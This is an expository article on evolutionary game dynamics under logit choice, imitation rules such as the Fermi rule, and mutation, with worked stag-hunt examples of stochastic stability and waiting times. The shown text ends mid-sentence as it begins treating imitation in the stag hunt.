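# Logit choice and imitation in evolutionary games: how noise, sampled peers and mutation shape long-run behaviour

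## Games, revision rules and long-run distributions

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members interact repeatedly, earn payoffs that depend on what others do, and adjust their behaviour by simple rules. Traulsen and Hauert's *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) traces the field's origins in biology to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who in the 1970s treated payoffs as reproductive success. A strategy that does well against the current mix of strategies leaves more offspring, and so spreads. Economists took an interest in the late 1980s, as Sandholm recounts in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, and it soon became clear that nearly the same equations describe people who learn and copy. In the economic version, agents choose their strategies instead of being born with them, and occasionally get a chance to switch.

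At that moment, the agent may compare the available strategies and usually, but not always, choose the best one. The standard model of this is logit choice. He may instead look at one or a few other people and copy whoever seems to be doing well, which is imitation. Or he may pick a strategy at random, which biologists call mutation and economists often call experimentation. All three are plausible sketches of how people behave, but they can lead a population to different outcomes in the same game. Some of these differences show up within a few hundred decisions. Others appear only in the share of time the population spends in each configuration over a very long horizon.

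### The population and its game

N agents play a symmetric two-player game with n strategies. The entry Aᵢⱼ of the payoff matrix A is the payoff to an agent who plays i against an agent who plays j. The population state x is the share of agents on each strategy. With two strategies, the share on strategy 1 is enough to describe it. In a large population, an agent who meets everyone else earns very nearly the expected payoff of their strategy, πᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ. The state is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could gain by switching alone.

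Each time step is a revision, in which one randomly chosen agent may switch strategies. The revision protocol gives the agent's probability of moving from strategy i to strategy j, given the payoffs and the population state. Because these probabilities depend only on the present state, the process is a Markov chain. With two strategies and N agents, the chain has N + 1 states in a row and moves at most one place per revision. Adding strategies quickly makes the chain too large to handle easily. *Analysis of these models*, a chapter of an online textbook on agent-based simulation, gives 167,668,501 possible states for 1,000 agents with four strategies. That is one reason so much of the theory concerns games with two strategies.

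The assumption that agents revise one at a time affects how the population moves between states. If many agents revise at once, simultaneous mistakes can move the population across the state space in a single jump rather than step by step.

### Three steps in a revision

Researchers have proposed dozens of protocols that are hard to compare by name. In *An Introduction to ABED*, which accompanies their free simulation software, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2018) split every revision into three steps: the agent assembles some candidates, learns a payoff for each, and chooses one. Described this way, most of the classic protocols differ in one or two settings.

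The candidates come either from the list of strategies or from the population. Under a direct protocol, the reviser considers his own strategy and some others from the list, regardless of how many agents use them. Under an imitative protocol, he considers himself and some other agents whom he meets at random, so popular strategies appear often, perhaps several times in one sample, and a strategy that nobody uses cannot appear. The number of candidates, including his own, is c.

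The simplest assumption about payoffs is complete matching, in which every candidate strategy earns its expected payoff against the whole population. Under limited matching, the agent sees only the results of a few encounters, which can change where the population ends up. Suppose two agents earn 2 each if both play strategy 1, 1 each if both play strategy 2, and nothing if they differ. Revisers look at one peer and copy him if he earned more. With expected payoffs, strategy 1 spreads whenever its share exceeds 1/3. If each agent's payoff instead comes from a single encounter, the threshold rises to about 0.382, as derived in *Analysis of these models*. A large population that starts with 35% on strategy 1 therefore moves toward strategy 1 under complete matching and toward strategy 2 under single encounters. Agents can also have limited information about the population itself. In *Sampling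 logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026), agents observe k others, treat that sample as the true population state, and make a logit choice based on it.

In the third step the agent picks one candidate. He might simply take the best. Under the logit rule each candidate h gets the weight exp(πₕ/η), and the agent picks with probability proportional to weight:

P(choose strategy j) = (sum of exp(πₕ/η) over candidates h playing j) / (sum of exp(πₕ/η) over all candidates)

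The noise level η determines how strongly payoffs affect choice. The agent nearly always takes the best candidate when η is small and picks almost evenly among the candidates when η is large. The exponential form can be justified by random shocks to payoffs, and it makes choice depend on payoff differences measured in units of η. Biologists write β = 1/η and call β the intensity of selection.

Three familiar rules follow from this one formula.

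If the protocol is direct and the agent considers every strategy, each strategy appears once, and the agent chooses strategy j with the ordinary logit probability exp(πⱼ/η) / Σₖ exp(πₖ/η).

If the protocol is imitative and c = 2, the agent compares himself with one random peer. He meets a user of strategy j with probability Nxⱼ/(N − 1), or about xⱼ in a large population. Dividing the top and bottom of the logit formula by exp(πⱼ/η) gives his chance of copying that peer:

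1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

This is the Fermi rule, named after a function in statistical physics. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, used it to cover every intensity of selection in one model, from pure chance at β = 0 to strict copying of the more successful as β grows without limit. The rule remains common, and *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) is one recent paper that analyses it. Only the payoff difference enters the rule, so if one strategy always beats another by the same amount, copying between them depends on that amount and not on the rest of the payoffs.

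If the protocol is imitative and c = N, the reviser considers the whole population. Strategy j then appears Nxⱼ times among the candidates, the N cancels, and he ends up on strategy j with probability

xⱼ exp(πⱼ/η) / Σₖ xₖ exp(πₖ/η)

which is the protocol behind the imitative logit dynamic. The xⱼ in front can go inside the exponential, as xⱼ exp(πⱼ/η) = exp((πⱼ + η ln xⱼ)/η). So this agent behaves like a direct logit chooser who adds η ln xⱼ to the payoff of every strategy. Since ln xⱼ is negative for any share below one, rarity works like a tax, and the tax rises with the noise level.

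One more imitative rule matters for the history of the subject, and it has no noise in it. Under pairwise proportional imitation, which *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025) credits to Dirk Helbing's work of 1992, the agent meets one peer, copies him only if the peer earns more, and does so with probability proportional to the payoff gap. The population flow from j to i is then proportional to xⱼxᵢ[πᵢ − πⱼ]₊, where the bracket means the gap if positive and zero otherwise. The flow back is xᵢxⱼ[πⱼ − πᵢ]₊. One of the two is always zero, and their difference is xᵢxⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ) whichever way the gap runs. Adding up over all j gives

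dxᵢ/dt = K · xᵢ(πᵢ − average payoff)

with K a constant that only sets the speed. This is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker wrote down in 1978 as a model of natural selection. A strategy grows in proportion to its margin over the population average, whether the cause is births or copying.

### One revision, worked through

Suppose 10% of a large population use strategy 1, which currently has a payoff of 3. The other 90% use strategy 2, which has a payoff of 2. The noise level is η = 1, and the next agent to revise currently uses strategy 2.

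Under direct logit, a revising player weighs e³ against e² and moves to strategy 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Under the Fermi rule, he has the same 0.73 chance of copying a user of strategy 1 once he meets one, but he meets one only one time in ten, so the overall probability is 0.07. Under imitative logit with c = N, the probability is 0.1e³/(0.1e³ + 0.9e²) = 0.23. The popularity adjustment lowers the effective payoff of strategy 1 from 3 to 0.70 and that of strategy 2 from 2 to 1.89.

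Changing the noise level separates the rules further.

| Chance that a user of strategy 2 moves to strategy 1 | η = 4 | η = 1 | η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Fermi rule (c = 2) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Imitative logit (c = N) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

As noise falls, an agent who samples the whole population becomes almost as likely to adopt a successful strategy as one who chooses directly, because the sample includes even rare strategies. A Fermi reviser's probability of switching to the successful strategy never exceeds 0.10, however low the noise, because nine times out of ten the sampled peer isn't using it.

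At η = 1, a current user of strategy 1 abandons it with probability 0.27 under direct logit, 0.24 under the Fermi rule and 0.77 under imitative logit with c = N. The last probability is high even though strategy 1 is better, because nine-tenths of the agents he considers use the other strategy. Strategy 1 still gains users on balance, since nine times as many agents can switch to it as can leave it.

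### Extinction, and why models add mutation

If a population following a purely imitative protocol reaches a monomorphic state, in which everyone uses the same strategy, it stays there permanently because agents have no other strategy to copy. Raising the noise level η does not change this, since logit noise only affects an agent's choice among his candidates, and in a monomorphic population all the candidates are the same. Under direct logit, the population can leave such a state because every available strategy has positive probability at every state.

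Under a rule like Fermi's, every finite population eventually reaches a monomorphic state, where all agents use the same strategy and no further change is possible. This happens even where the replicator equation predicts that two strategies coexist, although it can take an enormously long time. Which strategy takes over depends on the starting state and on chance. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that a single agent using it eventually converts everybody, and it equals 1/N if payoffs have no influence. With ten agents, a Fermi rule at β = 1 and a constant payoff advantage of 1, a lone user of the better strategy takes over with probability 0.63, and a lone user of the worse one with probability 0.00008. Payoffs therefore affect the outcome under pure imitation, but there is still no single long-run prediction, because a population that begins with everyone on the worse strategy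 remains there forever.

The usual remedy is mutation. With probability ε, the reviser ignores payoffs and peers and picks a strategy at random. Every state can then be reached from every other, and the influence of the starting point eventually fades. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) showed in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that when mutation is very rare, the process spends almost all its time at the monomorphic states and moves between them through occasional mutations.

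Papers define mutation differently, which can mislead readers who compare their figures. In Izquierdo and colleagues' software, a mutant picks uniformly among all strategies, including its current one. In Sandholm's (2012) *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents*, it picks only among the others. With two strategies, a small ε in the first convention has about the same effect as ε/2 in the second. The 2012 paper also offers an alternative to mutation, which is to give each strategy at least one committed agent who never switches, so that there is always someone to copy. This describes many markets and customs fairly well, since somebody always carries on in the old way, but mutation is more commonly used.

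### The stationary distribution

If every state can be reached from every other, the share of time the process spends in each state converges to a fixed value in the long run, wherever the process starts. These values form the stationary distribution μ. Finding μ generally means solving a large system of equations, but a simpler method exists when there are two strategies and one revision at a time.

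Let p(x) be the probability that the next revision raises the share of strategy 1 by one agent. The reviser must be a user of strategy 2, which has probability 1 − x, and must then switch. Let q(x) be the probability of a step down, which needs a user of strategy 1 who leaves. Then

μ(x)/μ(0) = p(0)/q(1/N) × p(1/N)/q(2/N) × … × p(x − 1/N)/q(x)

and the requirement that all the shares of time add up to one fixes μ(0).

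Between any two neighbouring states, the process cannot step up twice without stepping down in between, so in the long run it crosses in each direction equally often. The time spent at the lower state multiplied by its probability of stepping up must therefore equal the time spent at the upper state multiplied by its probability of stepping down. This gives the ratio of times for each pair of neighbours, and multiplying the ratios along the line compares any state with the bottom one. The process spends a lot of time at a state if the steps leading up to it are more likely than the steps leading back. Small advantages at each step compound, so in a large population the distribution tends to concentrate around a few states.

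An example with ten agents shows how the revision rule affects the long-run distribution. Suppose strategy 1 always pays 3, strategy 2 always pays 2, and η = 1. Under direct logit, each reviser chooses strategy 1 with probability 0.73 regardless of what the others do, so the long-run distribution is binomial. The most common state has eight agents on strategy 1, and all ten use it only about 4% of the time. Under the Fermi rule with ε = 0.01, all ten use it about 91% of the time.

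The two calculations use the same payoffs and noise level. A direct logit chooser picks the worse strategy, strategy 2, in 27% of his revisions, whatever the others are doing. An imitator whose nine peers all use the better strategy has no one to copy strategy 2 from, so he picks it only by mutation, on average once in 200 revisions. Imitation also slows the move away from the worse strategy. If all ten players start on strategy 2, a direct chooser leaves it at the first revision with probability 0.73, but the imitators wait 200 revisions on average for the first mutant.

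### The mean dynamic and stochastic stability

The stationary distribution describes an unlimited horizon. For shorter spans the usual tool is the mean dynamic, a differential equation for the population's expected motion. With two strategies it is just the expected inflow less the expected outflow,

dx/dt = p(x) − q(x)

where one unit of time contains N revisions, so that each agent expects one chance to revise. For a large population, p and q here take their limiting values as N grows. In the example with 10% on the better strategy, the share rises at a rate of 0.63 under direct logit, 0.13 under imitative logit with c = N and 0.04 under the Fermi rule. For the Fermi rule Traulsen and colleagues found the general form

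dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(π₁ − π₂)/2)

When β is small, the hyperbolic tangent is close to its argument, and the equation reduces to the replicator equation at speed β/2. When β is large, only the sign of the payoff difference matters. *Mean Dynamics*, a later chapter of the same textbook, models mutation by multiplying the original motion by 1 − ε and adding ε(1/n − xᵢ) for each strategy i, which pulls the population towards an even mix of the n strategies.

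The theorem that justifies the mean dynamic applies over a fixed time horizon. For any such horizon and any margin of error, the probability that the actual process stays within that margin of the mean dynamic's solution over the whole horizon approaches one as N grows. This follows from the law of large numbers, because a large population makes many revisions in a short interval at almost identical odds, and their randomness averages out. The horizon has to be fixed before N grows because, given unlimited time, even a large population will at some point make a long run of unlikely moves and leave a place where it would stay forever under the mean dynamic.

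The stationary distribution can take a very long time to describe behaviour well. *Analysis of these models* gives an example with 30 agents playing a Hawk-Dove game, in which Hawk is the better strategy against a Dove and Dove is the better strategy against a Hawk. Each revising agent looks at one random peer and copies it if that peer earned more in a single encounter, and the mutation rate is 10⁻¹⁰. The population starts with 28 Hawks and reaches an even mix of Hawks and Doves in roughly 390 revisions, as the mean dynamic predicts. It stays near that mix until about the ten-millionth revision. The stationary distribution, which puts most of its weight on a population of only Hawks, becomes a good description only after about ten billion revisions.

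With any mutation, the stationary distribution gives every state some weight. A state is stochastically stable if its weight stays positive in the limit as the noise goes to zero, the population grows, or both. When only one state is stochastically stable, the theory predicts a single long-run outcome even in a game with several equilibria. The mean dynamic alone cannot do this, because its outcome depends on the starting point.

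Letting ε go to zero may not be enough to select a single state. In the ten-agent Fermi example, the ratio of time spent with everyone on the better strategy to time spent with everyone on the worse one approaches e⁹, or about 8,100 to 1. The worse state still keeps some weight in this limit, so both states are stochastically stable by the definition. The worse state's weight vanishes only when N grows as well. In some games, including Hawk-Dove, the order of the two limits changes the answer.

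### In what sense these agents are boundedly rational

Classical game theory has each player reason about what the other expects him to expect, and so on without end. Traulsen and Hauert present bounded rationality as economists' answer to this regress, since people will not carry out the full analysis if gathering and processing information is costly. The agents here are bounded in that sense. They seldom reconsider their strategies, which is sensible if the game is one of many in their lives. When they do, they respond to current payoffs, without forecasting where the population is heading or trying to influence it. They also make mistakes, which η and ε measure in different ways.

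The rules require different amounts of knowledge, though, and direct logit requires more than one might expect of a noisy rule. The agent needs a payoff for every strategy, including those nobody has tried lately. As Izquierdo and colleagues point out, to get expected payoffs he must either meet everyone, know the population state and calculate them, or learn them from a central source. A Fermi reviser needs only his own payoff and one other person's, and can follow the rule without knowing the game or how many strategies it has.

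## A stag hunt under logit choice

Two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a stag hunter gets a payoff of 4 if their partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter gets 2.1 whatever their partner does. If x is the share of the population hunting stag, the expected payoffs are 4x for stag and 2.1 for hare, so stag is the better choice when x exceeds 0.525.

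Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria. A third equilibrium, at x = 0.525, is unstable. The stag equilibrium pays nearly twice as much as the hare equilibrium, but hare is risk-dominant because it earns 2.1 against an even mix of opponents, while stag earns 2. The question is where a population of noisy choosers ends up and how long it takes to get there.

### Where the logit rule comes from

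The exponential formula has two standard justifications. The older one adds random shocks to payoffs. An agent may misjudge payoffs or have temporary preferences that others don't observe, so he picks the strategy with the highest πⱼ + ηzⱼ, where the z's are independent shocks. Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, note that this yields the logit rule when the shocks follow the Gumbel, or double-exponential, distribution, in which the chance of a draw below z is exp(−exp(−z)).

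The calculation is short. Write t = exp(−zⱼ) for the shock to strategy j. Then t is a positive number with density exp(−t), and a rival strategy k falls short of j with probability exp(−t·exp((πₖ − πⱼ)/η)). Multiplying over all rivals and averaging over t gives

P(j is best) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−tS) dt = 1/S, where S = Σₖ exp((πₖ − πⱼ)/η)

and multiplying top and bottom by exp(πⱼ/η) turns 1/S into the logit formula. The noise level therefore measures the spread of the shocks, whose standard deviation is about 1.28η. At η = 0.5 that is 0.64, a sizeable error next to a hare worth 2.1.

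The other justification treats precision as costly. The agent chooses his probabilities pⱼ directly. Choosing at random is free, and concentrating on one option costs effort in proportion to the entropy he gives up. He maximises

Σⱼ pⱼπⱼ − η Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

At the optimum, πⱼ − η ln pⱼ must be the same for every strategy, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting a little probability from one to another. So pⱼ is proportional to exp(πⱼ/η), which is logit choice again. With two strategies, the penalty for choosing with complete certainty is η ln 2 higher than for tossing a coin, or 0.35 higher at η = 0.5. If everyone else hunts stag, the agent hunts stag with probability 0.978, because removing the remaining 2% would increase the penalty by more than it increased the payoff.

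Both interpretations produce the same probabilities, but they differ on why a lone hunter chooses hare when the others hunt stag. In the first, he may have a private reason to prefer hare that day, while in the second he is saving the effort of choosing more carefully.

If everyone chooses by logit and the population has settled down, the share hunting stag must equal the probability that a reviser picks stag:

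x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4x − 2.1)/η))

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this kind of consistency condition in 1995 as quantal response equilibrium, in which each player responds noisily to the noisy behaviour of the others. The solutions are exactly the rest points of the logit mean dynamic, dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−(4x − 2.1)/η)) − x. There may be several, and the equilibrium concept provides no criterion for choosing among them.

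### One rest point or three

Solving the equation numerically at several noise levels gives the following shares of stag hunters.

| Noise level η | Lower stable point | Unstable point | Upper stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02% | 53% | 99.95% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 55% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 60% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 17% | none | none |
| 1.2 | 39% | none | none |

At η = 0.5, a population settles near 97% stag if it starts above 55% and near 2% if it starts below. At η = 1.2, every population settles at 39%, wherever it starts.

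A feedback loop determines which rest points are stable. If the share of stag hunters rises by one percentage point, stag's payoff rises by 0.04, and near a rest point the chance that the next reviser picks stag rises by 4x(1 − x)/η points. The population returns to the rest point if this increase is below one point and moves further away if it is above one. At the middle rest point for η = 0.5 the increase is 1.98 points, so that point is unstable. At the lower one it is only 0.13, so that point is stable.

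Since x(1 − x) is at most a quarter, the feedback cannot exceed 1/η, so any disturbance dies out when η is above 1. At η = 1.2, the gap between two populations that start in different places shrinks at a rate of at least one-sixth per unit of time. Cianfanelli and Como prove more generally that, once the noise is high enough, every population game with any number of strategies has a single rest point, which the population approaches exponentially fast from any starting state.

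In this stag hunt, hare pays 2.1. As η falls past 0.826, a stable and an unstable rest point appear together at 71% stag, well away from the existing one at 13%. Gavin, Cao and Paarporn (2024), in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function*, show that every two-strategy coordination game has exactly one such threshold, and that games with a dominant strategy and anti-coordination games have none. They call the change a pitchfork bifurcation, but that shape occurs only in the balanced case, where hare pays exactly 2 and the single rest point at one half splits into three at η = 1.

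A period of confusion could raise η from 0.5 to 0.9 in a population hunting stag. If it lasts long enough, the share hunting stag falls to 17%. That share doesn't recover when η returns to 0.5, because 17% is below the 55% dividing line. It falls further, to 1.7%, and stays there.

### Potential and the binomial factor

At η = 0.5, the mean dynamic leaves two candidates for long-run behaviour. The stationary distribution shows which one the population spends more time near, and it has an unusually simple form under logit choice.

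Let K of the N agents hunt stag. A step up needs one of the N − K hare hunters to revise and pick stag, and the step back needs one of the K + 1 stag hunters to revise and pick hare. If each agent calculates payoffs against the other N − 1 people, both revisers see K stag hunters around them. They therefore face the same payoff difference, d(K) = 4K/(N − 1) − 2.1. Under logit the odds of choosing stag over hare are exp(d(K)/η), so the ratio of long-run times in neighbouring states is

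μ(K + 1)/μ(K) = (N − K)/(K + 1) × exp(d(K)/η)

Multiplying these ratios from 0 upwards gives

μ(K) = constant × N!/(K!(N − K)!) × exp(f(K)/η)

f(K) = 2K(K − 1)/(N − 1) − 2.1K

The function f is the game's potential, meaning that whenever one agent switches strategy, f changes by exactly as much as his payoff does. The potential is 0 when everyone hunts hare and −0.1N when everyone hunts stag. It falls to about −0.55N near the mixed equilibrium, so a population moving from one convention to the other has to pass through states with lower potential than either.

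The binomial factor counts the ways to choose which K agents hunt stag. With 20 agents, there is one way for nobody to hunt stag and 184,756 ways for ten to do so. Random revision alone therefore pulls the population towards an even mix, just as a set of tossed coins rarely comes up all heads. The factor applies when agents choose strategies directly, but not when they copy each other. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* gives the version for any number of strategies, which has a multinomial factor instead.

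The noise level η sets the relative weight of the two factors, because it divides the potential but not the count. *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States* (Sandholm, 2006) shows that in a large population the logarithm of μ per agent approaches f(x)/η + h(x), up to a constant, where f(x) = 2x² − 2.1x is the potential per agent and h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the entropy of the mix. The peaks and troughs of this expression are the rest points in the table. At η = 1.2 entropy dominates, and there is one peak at 39%. At η = 0.5 there are two peaks, with a trough between them at 55%.

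To find the taller peak, compare a state in which K agents hunt stag with its mirror image, in which K agents hunt hare. The binomial factors are equal and cancel. What remains is exact for every population size:

μ(K hunt stag)/μ(K hunt hare) = exp(−0.1(2K − N)/η)

So at every noise level, the population spends less time in any state with a stag majority than in its mirror image. The disadvantage per agent is small, but it compounds with N. At η = 0.5, a population of 20 spends about 2.2% of its time with a stag majority. The share falls to about one part in 14,000 with 50 agents and one part in 200 million with 100. Long-run behaviour therefore favours hare, although everyone would be better off hunting stag.

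### Counting mistakes

Logit choosers make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more. In the models that launched this literature, Kandori, Mailath and Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) and Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), agents play a best response except for occasional mutations, whose probability is the same in every state and does not depend on the payoff lost. As the mutation rate goes to zero, the population spends almost all of its time in the long run at whichever equilibrium takes more mutations to leave.

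In a population of 100 agents, a reviser prefers hare if at most 51 of the other 99 hunt stag. Starting from all hare, 52 agents must switch to stag by mistake before any reviser prefers stag. Starting from all stag, 48 mistaken switches to hare are enough to make a reviser prefer hare. If a reviser picks the worse strategy 1% of the time, the odds against a mistake are 99 to 1. The four extra mistakes needed to leave the all-hare state then make it 99⁴, or about 96 million, times as common as the all-stag state.

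Under logit choice, mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely. The 52 mistakes that lead away from hare lose 2.1 each at first and almost nothing at the end, for a total of 55.6. The 48 that lead away from stag start with a loss of 1.9 and total 45.6. The difference of 10 is the potential gap of 0.1N found earlier.

Uniform mistakes and logit both favour hare here for the same reason. Each state above 0.525, where stag is better, has a matching state equally far below 0.525 where hare is better by the same amount. The effects of these pairs on the long run cancel, which leaves only the states below 0.05, and hare is better in all of them. Any rule under which the chance of a mistake depends only on the size of the loss, and does not rise with it, will therefore favour hare. Sandholm's survey *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* states the theorem for a broad class of noisy best-response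 rules. When there are two strategies and payoffs are linear in x, as they are whenever agents meet in random pairs, all of these rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

### Curved payoffs and missing potentials

The pairing argument relies on payoffs that are linear in x. In an example from Sandholm's survey, the payoff is 2 for hare and 7x² for stag, which might describe a hunt that works well only with a large party. Stag is now better when x is above 0.534, so hare is still better over a wider range of states. But hare's advantage never exceeds 2, while stag's reaches 5.

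Sandholm computed the long-run behaviour of 100 agents under uniform mistakes and under logit choice. With a mutation rate of 0.10, nearly all the long-run probability falls on states where at least 88 agents hunt hare. Under logit with η = 0.25, virtually all of it falls on the single state where all 100 hunt stag. With uniform mistakes, only the width of the range of states where each action pays more matters, and hare's range is wider. Under logit, the size of the payoff differences matters too, and their total over all states, 7/3 − 2, favours stag.

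In this family of games, as noise vanishes, logit selects stag once the payoff to full cooperation is more than three times the payoff to hare. Uniform mistakes select it only when the ratio exceeds four. The probit rule, which comes from normally distributed payoff shocks, is even more sensitive to large losses than logit, because the exponent in the probability of a mistake grows with the square of the loss. With stag at 5.75x² and hare at 2, a ratio just under three, probit selects stag while logit and uniform mistakes both select hare. None of these distributions is obviously right, and a modeller could easily choose one for convenience.

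Sandholm also found that a strategy is selected in the long run under every rule in his class if, for every a ≥ 0, the range of states where its payoff exceeds its rival's by more than a is at least as wide as the range where its rival's payoff exceeds its own by that much. Risk dominance requires this only at a = 0.

The level of noise can matter as well as its form. In the 2006 paper, Sandholm built a game with one equilibrium where everyone uses strategy 1 and another near an even split. Under logit choice, the population settles in the long run near the first equilibrium if η is below about 0.06 and near the second if η is above it, because the binomial factor favours even mixes. Letting noise go to zero would therefore give the wrong prediction for a population with quite modest noise. The stag hunt doesn't have this problem, because its mirror-image formula holds at every η.

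All of these calculations need a potential. With two strategies and one population, one always exists, because adding up payoff differences along the line of states defines it. With three or more strategies, switches can form a closed loop, as when an agent moves from the first strategy to the second, then to the third, then back to the first. An exact potential exists only if the switching agents' payoff gains add up to zero along every closed loop, whether one agent switches or several do. Otherwise the formula for μ no longer holds.

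In *The Logit-Response Dynamics* (2010), Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Nick Netzer found that logit choice still leads to Nash equilibria in games with a potential that tracks only best responses, a wider class than games with an exact potential. Outside the narrower class, however, it need not select the state that maximises the potential. They also examined how much selection depends on which players can revise at the same time. Staudigl (2012) cites their paper as one reason to distrust selection results, alongside an older and broader objection.

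### Can mistakes select anything?

Bergin and Lipman (1996) raised that objection in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, challenging the assumption that the mutation rate is the same in every state. If mutations represent experiments, they argued, people surely experiment less when they are doing well. Someone in a population of hare hunters may try stag in the hope that others follow, but when everyone already hunts stag, nobody can hope for anything better.

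Their example is a stag hunt with different numbers. Strategy 1 earns 8 against itself and 0 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 earns 4 against strategy 1 and 6 against itself. Strategy 1 is better only when more than 60% of agents use it, so in a large population about 40% of the agents must make mistakes to leave the efficient equilibrium, and about 60% to leave the inefficient one. With equal mutation rates, the long-run prediction is therefore the inefficient equilibrium. If the mutation rate is instead ε in the states that lead to the inefficient equilibrium and ε^α in the states that lead to the efficient one, the probability of leaving the efficient equilibrium is of order ε^(0.4αN), and that of leaving the inefficient one is of order ε^(0.6N). The prediction then becomes the efficient equilibrium if α is greater than 3/2.

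In the game with hare at 2.1 the two counts are much closer, so α need only exceed 0.525/0.475, or about 1.11. If 100 agents pick stag by mistake 1% of the time when hare is better, and pick hare by mistake 0.6% of the time when stag is better, the population spends more than 500 times as long in the all-stag state as in the all-hare state. With both rates at 1%, the all-hare state had an advantage of 96 million to one.

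Bergin and Lipman's theorem applies to any process without mutations and any long-run distribution that the process allows, including any division of time between its equilibria. Mutation rates that vary from state to state can bring the process with mutations arbitrarily close to that distribution, however small the rates are required to be. Adding small mutations therefore narrows down the long-run outcomes only if there are restrictions on how the rates differ between states.

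Bergin and Lipman acknowledge that the original selection result survives if the rates in different states are fixed multiples of one another and all shrink together. In the example with 1% and 0.6%, lowering both rates in the same ratio gives hare the lead again once the first falls below about 0.2%. The reversal lasts only if the rates go to zero at different speeds. Whether that is reasonable depends on what mistakes are, and Bergin and Lipman complained that the literature had no model of them. They left open whether the search for restrictions would turn up any interesting ones.

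Lawrence Blume took up the question in *How Noise Matters*, a 1994 working paper published in revised form in 2003. He accepts that the source of noise can be left unmodelled only if the results don't depend too much on its nature. His answer is that symmetry is enough to ensure this when agents meet in random pairs. Noise is symmetric if the odds of an error depend on how much better one strategy is and not on which one it is. Bergin and Lipman's example violates symmetry because the same payoff gap produces different error rates on the two sides of the dividing line. For curved payoffs, Blume also needs a bound on how lopsided the payoff functions are, which fits with the rules having given different results in the nonlinear stag hunt.

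Symmetry is also a restriction that needs justification. One argument derives mistakes from agents' incentives. In *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, van Damme and Weibull (2002) let agents choose how carefully to act, with a control cost for greater care, much as in the entropy story. Mistakes lose more payoff in the risk-dominant equilibrium (2.1 against 1.9 in this stag hunt), so agents make fewer of them there, which restores selection of that equilibrium. A later article, *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005), accepts the result but argues that it comes from agents' attention to payoff losses and that control costs are incidental.

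This answers the objection only if people attend to losses in the game at hand. The experimenting hare hunters in Bergin and Lipman's story instead consider what they might gain if others followed. They look ahead, which logit agents never do. Laboratory experiments would have to show which description is more accurate.

### How long selection takes

Suppose everyone starts out hunting stag and η is 0.5. The stationary distribution overwhelmingly favours hare, but the population must first cross the valley of unlikely mixed states. With 20 agents, it takes about 28,000 revisions on average, or 1,400 per agent, before half of them hunt hare. With 50 agents it takes nearly two million revisions per agent, and with 100 it takes more than 200 billion per agent. If people reconsidered once a day, this would take about four years in the group of 20 and nearly 5,000 years in the group of 50.

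In a larger population, the long-run prediction is sharper but takes longer to come true, because the advantage of hare and the depth of the valley both grow in proportion to N. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) gives general bounds on how long a large population stays near a stable point of its mean dynamic. Lowering η makes the wait even longer. Sandholm (2006) calls this the waiting-time critique and regards it as a reason to prefer selection results that hold at substantial noise levels.

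One way out is to change who meets whom. Glenn Ellison's *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) places agents on a circle where they play only with their neighbours. Suppose each agent plays the stag hunt with the two people next to him, and everyone hunts stag until one agent hunts hare by mistake. Each of his neighbours now has one partner of each kind, and earns 2 on average from stag and 2.1 from hare. If one of them switches to hare before the original agent corrects himself, the two adjacent hare hunters have no reason to switch back, and hare spreads around the circle in both directions. A single mistake can therefore be enough to move the whole population to hare, however large it is. Moving from hare to stag takes mistakes by about half the circle, because an agent with even one hare-hunting neighbour earns more from hare.

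Ellison's *Basins of Attraction...* (2000) shows that a population generally changes faster when it can pass through intermediate resting places, because the necessary mistakes don't all have to happen at once.

Selection can also be fast without a special network. In *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (2013), Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young found that when everyone interacts with everyone and noise is fairly small but not vanishing, the expected waiting time can stay bounded as the population grows. This happens because above the bifurcation's threshold noise level the upper rest point no longer exists, so the mean dynamic carries the population to the selected equilibrium with no valley to cross. In the stag hunt with η = 0.9, a large population that starts with everyone hunting stag reaches an even split after about 20 revisions per agent.

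Choices are imprecise at that noise level, and 17% of the population goes on hunting stag. When hare pays 2.1, the two equilibria are so nearly balanced that only heavy noise can move the population away from the risk-dominated one. If hare paid 3, less noise would be enough, and the upper rest point would vanish at η = 0.28. At η = 0.3, an agent revising its choice among stag hunters would pick hare only 3.4% of the time. Even so, a large population would go from all stag to an even split in about nine revisions per agent, and would end with fewer than one stag hunter in 10,000.

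## The same stag hunt when agents copy one another

Suppose a hunter who reconsiders looks at one other hunter, chosen at random, and either copies him or carries on as before, instead of working out what stag and hare would earn. The payoffs stay the same. A stag hunter earns 4 if he meets another stag hunter and 0 if he meets a hare hunter, while a hare hunter earns 2.1.

Let K of the N agents hunt stag. The number rises by one if a hare hunter revises, meets a stag hunter and copies him. Write a(K) for the chance that he copies once they have met, and b(K) for the chance that a stag hunter copies a hare hunter he has met. The ratio of long-run times in neighbouring states is then

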